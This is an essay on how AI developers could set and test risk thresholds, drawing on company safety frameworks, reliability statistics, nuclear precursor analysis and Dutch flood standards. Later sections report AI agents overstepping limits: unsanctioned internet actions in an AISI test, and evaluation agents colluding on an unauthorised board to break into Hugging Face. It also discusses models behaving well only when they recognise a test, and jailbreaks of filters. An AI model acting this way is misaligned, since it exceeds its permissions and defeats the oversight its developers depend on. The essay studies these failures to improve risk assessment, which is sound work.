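| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | "Heightened risk", undefined | No clear, binding commitment |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes | Reduce risk to "moderate levels", undefined | Stop development if safeguards fail |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion, for misuse only | No accepted probability | "May" shut the system down temporarily |

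OpenAI and xAI put very different numbers on severity. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's figure and the state laws' cut-off but fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company that planned only for harms on OpenAI's scale could miss some that state law requires it to manage. It could write a separate document for legal purposes, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its main policy.

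OpenAI also set a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if the company can make a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. This capability threshold is unusually concrete, but it measures the speed of progress, and one would need a separate argument to estimate how likely a disaster becomes at that speed.

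Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels", the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, the company called its levels exploratory and declined to set explicit criteria for accepting risk. xAI set a risk tolerance for misuse but not for loss of control. The companies' hesitation to put a number on these risks is understandable, because they have the least historical data, but people outside each company cannot tell how much of this risk it is prepared to take.

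Several frameworks measured risk relative to what other companies did. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model might not meet it if a rival's model already enabled the same outcome. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. This reasoning may be correct for each company alone, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

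Companies have also revised their thresholds. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version centres on documents called Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, according to the company's page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could therefore make different decisions about two models with the same estimated risk, depending on how close its rivals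 were at the time.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI based their assessment on a risk management framework that Campos and others at the same organisation had proposed. They turned it into 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers initially scored each company on every criterion, and two more checked the scores for consistency. A score of 0% meant no mention of the criterion in the company's framework, 10% meant bare acknowledgement, 50% meant a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% meant an exemplary commitment.

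Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis, the group of criteria that includes risk thresholds. That was the lowest of the four groups.

One criterion was whether a company stated its risk tolerance, the most risk it would accept, as a product of severity and probability. No company did, and none scored above 10%. The word "product" is debatable, since Kaplan and Garrick object to multiplying the two, but a company that stated them as a pair would at least have given both. OpenAI scored 10% because it put rough numbers on severe harm, though it did not make clear what probability of that harm it would accept. Meta also scored 10%, for expressing hope that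 others would work on quantifying risks and benefits.

The companies scored higher where a description in words was enough. Meta scored 75% for listing the outcomes it wanted to prevent, and eight of the twelve scored at least 25%. But almost none explained how they had chosen their risk tolerance, and none scored above 10% for setting numerical limits on their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Without such limits, nobody can do the kind of calculation that determines how strong a fuel depot's safeguards must be.

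Two companies outside the table came closer to stating likelihood. Cohere, which came last overall with 8%, rated the likelihood and severity of various harms from "low" to "very high". Nvidia scored risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. Neither company connected its ratings to specific scenarios that lead to catastrophe.

These scores measure what companies promised on paper. A company with careful private practices could score badly. One that set its thresholds far too high could score well, because companies get credit for having a threshold whether or not it is safe. The standard is deliberately more demanding than current practice, and SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it assessed, that of the Emirati company G42. Other reviewers ranked the companies differently. These limitations cast little doubt on the finding about probabilities, since anyone can check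 whether a public document contains a probability.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues describe how a company could derive a capability threshold instead of choosing one by intuition. The company first sets a limit on risk. It then builds a risk model, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

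In an invented example, a developer will accept at most an average of one attack every 10,000 years that kills more than 1,000 people and would not have succeeded without its model. It expects 20 serious attempts a year. Its safeguards fail to stop 1 in 50, so 0.4 attempts a year get the model's help. Specialists estimate how much help from models with different scores on a test of laboratory skills adds to an attacker's chance of success.

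| Test score | Added chance of success per assisted attempt | Added attacks per year | Highest failure rate the safeguards may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 |
| 60% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 80% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,000 |

With the current safeguards, the capability threshold is a score of 60%, before any safety margin. A model that scores 80% would exceed the risk limit by a factor of 40, and the developer could release it only with safeguards that fail at most once in 2,000 attempts.

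The developer can measure the test score, but the second column is based on expert judgement. If the specialists have underestimated the added chance of success by a factor of ten, the true threshold is 40%. The threshold would also fall to 40% if the number of attempts rose from 20 to 200 a year, even with the same model and safeguards. A developer therefore has to monitor the outside world as well as its own models, and ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this.

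According to the SaferAI assessment, no company has published a derivation of this kind. Most have no numerical limit on risk to start from. Some have done part of the second step. Meta described scenarios that could lead to each of its catastrophic outcomes, and xAI listed five steps someone might take to make a biological or chemical weapon with AI. But no company published probabilities for its scenarios. Google DeepMind got the highest score, 50%, for linking its thresholds and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk, because it explained why particular abilities require stronger security. Six companies scored 10% or less.

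Capability thresholds set without a derivation may be too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies seemed to ask mainly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely it was to do so. A company that ignores likelihood may restrict a model whose dangerous abilities few people would be willing or able to misuse, and may underrate an ability that looks less alarming but that thousands of people would exploit.

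### Should a risk threshold decide the matter?

Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds should inform, but not determine, both decisions about releasing a model and the choice of capability thresholds. They favor risk thresholds mainly because these concern the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. A risk threshold also gives a company a reason to act on its risk estimates. A regulator that limits risk doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which could soon be out of date. The company can look for cheaper or better ones, although the regulator then needs enough expertise to check the company's estimates.

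The strongest objection is that the risk estimates are unreliable. Researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to attack and which targets are vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues accept this objection, so they would not base a decision on a risk estimate alone. They expect that better methods and data on near misses would justify relying on the estimates more.

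Some people object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developer to foresee or answer for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem, and that a regulator can specify which effects count. They think the case for a limit is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user. The state laws take a similar approach, covering single incidents and a short list of dangerous behaviours.

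To counter the incentive to produce low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, having regulators check the estimates, or giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor. One assessor might estimate the chance of acquiring a pathogen, for instance, and another the chance of releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the final result. But splitting the work can introduce an error. Suppose five assessors each give an attacker a 10% chance of completing their step. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing all five. If a group that completes the first step is skilled enough to have a 50% chance at each of the other four, the chance is 1 in 160. To avoid this error, each assessor would need to estimate the chance for a group that had already completed the earlier steps.

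Finally, choosing the limit requires judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgements, without stating them, whenever they release a model. Most regulators in other industries seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. Shipping regulators were more systematic. They calculated how much benefit aviation provides, measured by company revenue, for each death it causes, and applied the same ratio to ships. This would be difficult for AI because revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit ultimately, but encourage companies to start experimenting with their own.

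In practice, executives could let an estimate "inform" their decision just by reading it before doing what they had already planned. Koessler and colleagues offer firmer versions, in which an estimate above the limit could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release, or to run more tests with outside evaluators. Such a rule seems better suited to an unreliable estimate than either a strict ban or complete discretion, because the company could still argue that the estimate was wrong but would have to convince someone who could block the release.

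## What tests and near misses can show about likelihood

A safeguard that fails once in 2,000 attempts has a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 test attacks without a failure. A developer that sees no failures in such a test therefore cannot claim that its safeguard never fails, but it can rule out much higher failure rates, because a safeguard that fails once in 50 attempts would almost certainly have failed during the test. The developer can also calculate the highest failure rate consistent with seeing no failures.

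### The rule of three

Suppose each of n trials fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

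| Claim | Clean record needed for a 95% bound |
|---|---|
| Fails at most 1 time in 10 | About 30 trials |
| Fails at most 1 time in 10,000 | About 30,000 trials |
| At most one event in 10,000 years | About 30,000 years |
| At most one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. If a laboratory tested 1,000 systems that were all slightly worse than the bound, about 50 would pass, and the claim that the rate is below the bound would be false for all of them.

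A single failure in n trials raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A developer that sees one failure in 30,000 trials would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to support a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. It would also have to leave the system unchanged, without fixing the failure.

An AI developer can run 30,000 trials, but the result is a failure rate per trial. A model that failed on 1 in 10,000 requests and received a billion requests a day would fail 100,000 times a day. The trials also have to be independent. If a developer samples 100 answers to each of 300 prompts, and each prompt either always works or never does, it has effectively run only 300 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.01%.

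### Four years without a catastrophe

The public has used chatbots such as ChatGPT since late 2022, and in those roughly four years no AI catastrophe has occurred. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 53%, so someone with no other evidence could not rule out a better-than-even chance of a catastrophe next year.

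The bound also assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard had doubled every year, the same clean record would be consistent with a hazard as high as 0.2 in the first year, 1.6 in the fourth and 3.2 in the fifth, which is the coming year. A hazard of 3.2 means a 96% chance of a catastrophe that year. The bound further assumes that people would have noticed any catastrophe and attributed it to AI. If they would have missed half of such events, the bound on the constant hazard doubles to 1.5 a year.

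The worst outcomes pose a further problem, which philosophers call an observation selection effect, because nobody can look back on a past in which everyone died. If the yearly extinction hazard is 1%, the chance of surviving four years is 96%, compared with 14% if the hazard is 50%. Survival therefore seems to favour the lower hazard by a factor of seven. But anyone who asks which hazard is true has survived either way, so on one view survival is no evidence for either and the factor is one.

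Others reject this conclusion. The philosopher John Leslie, writing about why the universe is suited to life, imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival would be some evidence that the hazard is low. The dispute matters more for a limit on extinction than for a threshold of 1,000 deaths, since almost everyone would survive the smaller event and could record it. When setting a limit on extinction, people should not treat a long history of survival as if it were a long series of clean tests.

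### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

The same arithmetic applied when engineers began to put software in control of aircraft. Two papers in 1993 argued that testing could not show that such software met its targets. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave the example of the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They did not consider this limit too strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from each critical system, and an aircraft has many of these systems.

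They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a program run for a time t₀ without failing. In their model, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for some length of time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about 1 chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An observer must watch it run for a billion hours before giving it an even chance of running for another billion. To give it an even chance of lasting a million hours after only 1,000 hours of tests, the observer must have more or less believed before testing that it would last that long.

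Could other evidence supply that belief? Littlewood and Strigini went through the candidates:

- Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often go first. In one system, testers needed about twelve times as much running time to make the average time between failures less than four times as long.
- A development method with a perfect record gives limited comfort. After n successes in n projects, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure.
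- Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.
- Separate teams can write several versions of a program, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

They found that combining these sources helps but does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to see even one failure. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or one in ten billion per hour. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also extrapolated from the improvement after each repair. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs.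 If that trend had continued, reaching the target would have required removing 23 bugs, the last of which would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4, its strictest level, even though Part 7 of the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

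AI developers can test many more copies of a system than aircraft makers can, because copies of an AI model are cheap. Butler and Finelli assumed that a company could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of an expensive system. They allowed that testing might be feasible for a system that receives few inputs in service and can be run much faster than real time in tests. For example, a system that handles one input a day would take about 16 months to test if each trial took a tenth of a second. By comparison, 10,000 copies of an AI model doing one-minute tasks could complete 3 billion runs in about seven months. Someone or something would still have to judge all 3 billion results, which would record only what the model did in a test, not whether a catastrophe would follow.

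### Starting from a partial belief

Developers usually have some idea of how often a system will fail before they test it, because they know how they built it and how similar systems performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then gives more weight to the rates under which the observed results were likely.

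When the data include many failures, the choice of prior hardly matters, but catastrophic failures don't provide such data. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that even when one occurs, engineers normally redesign the system, which makes the record obsolete. Analysts are left with records with no failures, so their conclusions depend heavily on the prior. Choosing a prior for convenience may add optimism that no evidence supports.

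Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000." Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method reports the least favourable answer that any of them gives.

Suppose a developer holds this belief about a filter and wants to be 95% confident that the filter fails at most once in 1,000 attempts. For a clean record, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but failures are as hard to detect as possible. One can picture 1,000 filters, 900 of the better kind and 100 of the worse. After 830 clean trials, about 828 of the better filters would still have a perfect record, and so would about 44 of the worse ones. Of the filters with perfect records,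 828 out of 872, or 95%, meet the claim. In symbols, with θ for the 90%, the confidence after n clean trials is

θ(0.9999)^n ÷ [θ(0.9999)^n + (1 − θ)(0.999)^n].

The result depends on how strong the initial belief was:

| Initial confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed to claim 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 830 |
| 50% | About 3,270 |
| 10% | About 5,710 |
| Rule of three, which uses no prior belief | About 3,000 |

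A developer that began with 95% confidence would need no trials. The method does not specify how to set that initial confidence, and a developer that overstates it can avoid most of the testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, later turned out to be sound. AI developers have few such records for safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

With the partial belief above, the method also cannot support a claim that the filter is better than 1 in 10,000, however many clean trials there are, because the belief gives no reason to expect anything better. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. The rule of three gives 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer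 than people needs 69 million, and one who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the most pessimistic prior depends on the claim, so an analyst cannot use one prior for everything. The prior that is worst for "the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000" differs from the one that is worst for "the next 500 attempts will all fail to get through". Using the wrong one makes the result too optimistic. They also report earlier findings that small departures from independence between trials can have a large effect.

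### From sampled outputs to rare ones

All of these calculations treat a trial as a pass or a failure. Tests of language models can provide more detail, because a developer can repeat the same request many times and measure how often the model gives a dangerous answer. A request that the model refused in a single trial may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such small probabilities to forecast failures that never occurred in the test.

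The researchers call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. As the number of requests grows, the most dangerous one tends to have a higher elicitation probability, q, and −log q shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in requests. The researchers fit this curve to the ten most dangerous requests in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

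Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst of 100 requests gets a dangerous answer one time in a million (10⁶), and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, it should be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then get a dangerous answer about one time in 60, although the developer tested only 1,000 requests and may never have seen such an answer.

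To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were. The average error over all settings was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the worst.

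For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way to give the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of those cases. They also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown under different instructions. Those forecasts covered only multiple-choice questions, and a model's choices there may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

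A tenfold error is tolerable if the estimate is 1,000 times below the threshold, but it makes an estimate close to the threshold useless. The forecasts also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. A company that handles billions of requests a day would have to extrapolate much further, with no way to check the answer beforehand. Jones and colleagues think the curve would continue, but their experiments cannot confirm it.

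Later work makes rare outputs more common and then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for one request at a time. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe and sample from the altered version. If it gives a particular dangerous answer 100 times as often as the original does, they count each occurrence as a hundredth of an answer. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that probability, a developer who drew 500 samples from the original model would expect to see 0.05 dangerous answers, and if none appeared, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6%.

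*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours without access to the model's internals. Its method, RareTrap, generates random prompts and keeps those with the most extreme results, for example the top tenth. It then searches for similar prompts and again keeps the most extreme. If it keeps the top tenth twice, and 30% of the last group reach the level of interest, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. An estimate took as few as 200 evaluations. The paper tests the method on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it measures only excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but do not cause deaths.

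Eshra and colleagues draw their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. OpenAI's method simulates conversations like those in deployment, but OpenAI notes that it loses precision when an event is rare enough. A developer can currently choose between a realistic estimate of common failures and a precise estimate of rare ones under unrealistic conditions. Ordinary red teaming, in which testers search for whatever breaks the model, gives neither estimate, because it doesn't measure how often users would run into the failures it finds.

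### What the tests take for granted

A failure rate measured in testing applies to deployment only if the trials resemble deployment. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same software can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert one rate into the other. Suppose a model fails on every request in an unusual format and on no others, and such requests make up 1% of real use. Its failure rate in use is 1%, but a test that leaves out those requests would produce no failures however long it ran, so the developer could calculate a bound far below 1%.

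The model must also stay the same, but AI developers replace models within months. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much old evidence counts after a change. If the company updates the software of the self-driving car that has completed its 69 million clean miles, the old miles still count in full when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original did, because the strong initial belief applied to the old version and the assessor has a weaker one about the new version. A developer that carries a safety claim from one model to the next needs to state how sure it is that the new one is at least as safe, and why.

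An AI model, unlike aircraft software, might recognise that it is being tested and decide to be careful. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in some of the tasks it takes to be real. Then only 150 of 3,000 clean trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.1% to 2%. In general, the bound is 3/(n × (1 − r)), where n is the number of clean trials and r is the share of tests the model recognises. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials gives any bound. The developer would have to estimate r, which would be hard if the model recognised tests without saying so. More realistic tests, or samples from actual use, address the problem better than a larger number of artificial tests.

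Finally, the calculations treat attackers' requests as random draws. If 1 in 100,000 prompts defeats a filter completely, a test with 30,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of missing all such prompts. The weakness causes little harm until someone finds one of these prompts and shares it. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt and left adaptive ones for later work. If a developer counts each attacker's whole campaign as one attempt, a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the success rate requires 30,000 campaigns by skilled testers with no successes, which few companies could pay for.

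### Precursors

When disasters are too rare to count, investigators can count events that went part of the way toward one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this systematically since 1979, looking for incidents at nuclear plants that completed part of the path to reactor core damage. Its analysts take a model of the plant, enter the failures that happened as certain, leave everything else at its usual probability, and calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. An incident counts as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

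Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators fails to start, but the other works and no damage occurs. If the second generator fails one time in 20, and staff would then fail to restore power in time one time in 10, the incident had a 1 in 200 chance of ending in core damage. These figures are invented, but analysts take real ones from long records of how often generators and pumps fail.

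Analysts can learn much more about likelihood from precursors than from an absence of accidents. If reactors had operated for a total of 1,000 years with no core damage, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 a year. If analysts also found 20 precursors, with an average chance of 1 in 1,000 of ending in core damage, they could estimate the rate at 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 50,000 a year. That is 150 times lower than the bound. The extra information comes from the plant model used to calculate those chances, so the estimate omits any route to an accident that is missing from the model.

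AI has begun to produce precursors, but nobody has a model of the remaining steps with failure rates taken from experience.

### Unsanctioned actions in a 2026 test

In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions on the live internet. That is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%, so a fairly small test pins down the rate of this one step to within a factor of about three. If none of the 122 runs had included such actions, the upper bound would have been much lower, at 2.5%.

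The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and only if the runs were independent. If many runs repeated the same few tasks, they might provide no more information than 30 independent runs, and the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 23%.

The rate is specific to the combination of model, task, tools and instructions tested. A model with no access to the live internet would have scored zero. A longer task gives a model more opportunities to overstep, and a model may be more likely to overstep when it cannot finish a task within the rules. The rate would also change with the wording of the rules, the testers' definition of an unsanctioned action, and any filters or monitoring that a commercial product adds. If only one deployed task in 50 resembled the tested ones, and the model never overstepped in the others, the rate in deployment would be about 0.16%.

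To get from there to a severe harm, several more things would have to happen:

1. The action reaches a system whose failure could hurt people.
2. The model gains enough control over that system to do damage.
3. Neither the developer nor the system's owner stops it in time.
4. The damage grows to the size named in the threshold, such as 1,000 deaths.

The 8.2% rate provides no information about these four later steps. Suppose someone believes that each has a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe per run would then be between about 8 in a million and 8 in 100 trillion. The four guesses make this estimate uncertain by a factor of 100 million, and uncertainty in the measured rate adds a factor of three. Another thousand runs of the same test would reduce only the uncertainty in the measured rate. AISI or a developer would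 learn more from testing the later steps, for instance by measuring how often monitoring staff notice an unsanctioned action and how long they take to stop it.

The finding is still strong evidence against some claims. A developer could not rule out catastrophe on the grounds that its model stays within its permissions if the model oversteps them in one run out of twelve. It would have to rely on the barriers that come later.

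### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents got through some of those later barriers. During an OpenAI evaluation of their hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

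The break-in is one event for statistical purposes, because the agents communicated and their decisions were therefore not independent. Dividing 700 by 1,200 to get 58% does not give a valid failure rate. Estimating a rate from one event requires knowing how many comparable evaluations took place without such an event, and developers don't generally publish that number.

A precursor analysis would instead list which barriers failed. The isolation between agents failed, as did the separation between the evaluation and the outside world, and Hugging Face's own defences. Detection was also slow. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. That delay is a real observation for the third step in the list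 above.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. That aim limited the harm, but nobody had designed it as a safeguard, so an analyst using LOPA would give it no credit. The analyst would have to ask what agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done, and how likely such an aim is. The incident provides no rate for either. It also happened in a hacking test, where agents were meant to attack something, so it is weaker evidence about an agent that handles invoices than about agents in other cyber evaluations.

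One incident can nevertheless be strong evidence against a claim of high reliability. Suppose a developer claims that its containment fails at most once in 10,000 evaluations, and the first break-out occurs by the 100th (both numbers are invented). If the claim were true, the chance of a break-out by then would be at most 1%. The developer could repair the containment and argue that the old failure no longer counts, but it could not then assume that the old successes still count. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software repairs, which can introduce new faults. The only way they saw to become confident in a repair was to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

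## Why severity is hard to estimate

Dutch engineers can estimate how many people would die in a flood that has never happened. *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, by Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, multiplies four numbers: the population behind the dikes, the share living where the water would reach, the share of those who would not get away in time, and the share of those remaining who would die. It puts the last figure at 1% on the coast and 0.5% along rivers, where people get more warning. If 100,000 people live behind the dikes on the coast, half of them where the water would reach, and a fifth of that half leave in time, about 400 would die.

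An AI developer has no comparable figures for an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid. It doesn't know how many people would be exposed, how fast they could react or what share would die. Estimating the harm in each place separately can also miss disasters that strike many places together. In 1953 the Dutch dikes broke in about 140 places, across some ten of today's flood areas. A flaw in a widely used AI model could also cause harm in many places at once.

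### Limits that tighten with the death toll

Under a limit on expected deaths, a 1% chance of 100 deaths counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, since both amount to one expected death. Regulators who want to be stricter about the larger accident draw a steeper limit line on the F-N graph, which plots the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. When N rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls more than tenfold.

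The Dutch criterion for industrial sites caps the yearly chance of an accident with N or more deaths at 0.001/N². TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls this limit risk averse because the allowed chance falls by a factor of 100 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of ten. Under a risk-neutral limit, the allowed chance would fall only by a factor of ten. The last column below shows a risk-neutral limit with the same starting point.

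| Deaths, at least | Dutch limit per year | Risk-neutral limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |

The last row extends the formula far beyond any accident its designers had in mind. The 1% chance of 100 deaths exceeds the formula's limit by a factor of 100,000, and the one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths exceeds it by a factor of a billion.

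Dutch officials first wrote the criterion for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, then applied it to all major chemical sites. It was a reference value. According to Omgevingsweb, a Dutch site on planning law, it was an earlier rule that authorities could depart from if they gave reasons. For transport routes, a decree in Staatsblad (2013), the Dutch official gazette, set a line with the same slope that was ten times more lenient.

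The usual argument for such a line is that people mind 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 deaths in separate traffic accidents. Jonkman and colleagues point to psychological studies in which "dread", or the potential for catastrophe, helps explain how people perceive risks. A large accident may also do more harm per victim, for example by filling the hospitals that other patients need. But that is a reason to include the extra deaths in the severity estimate. A regulator who then also uses a steeper line to account for them counts them twice.

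The argument against aversion to large accidents is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can spend the same money to prevent either ten expected deaths in small accidents or two in a rare large one. A limit line that is strict only about large accidents could push the regulator towards the second choice, and eight more people would die on average. Jonkman and colleagues add that the Dutch line applied equally to very different sites, although reducing risk cost much more at some than at others. The safety consultancy TÜV reports on its page *Societal risk criteria* that regulators' limit lines differ by a factor of more than 100, and it considers the Dutch line so restrictive that it questions the line's merits.

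A steep line also makes the result more sensitive to errors in severity. If a developer underestimates the death toll by a factor of ten, the Dutch formula allows a likelihood 100 times too high. When Jonkman and colleagues ranked Dutch flood areas against a line of this slope, the ranking depended much more on the estimated deaths than on the chance of flooding. This was partly because the formula squares the number of deaths and partly because the areas had fairly similar chances of flooding.

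A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed another way to build in aversion, by adding three times the standard deviation (a measure of how widely outcomes vary) to the expected number of deaths per year and limiting the total. For the two risks with one expected death each, the totals are about 31 and 3,001. The method works only if the standard deviation is finite, which isn't true of some kinds of disaster.

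### Heavy-tailed losses

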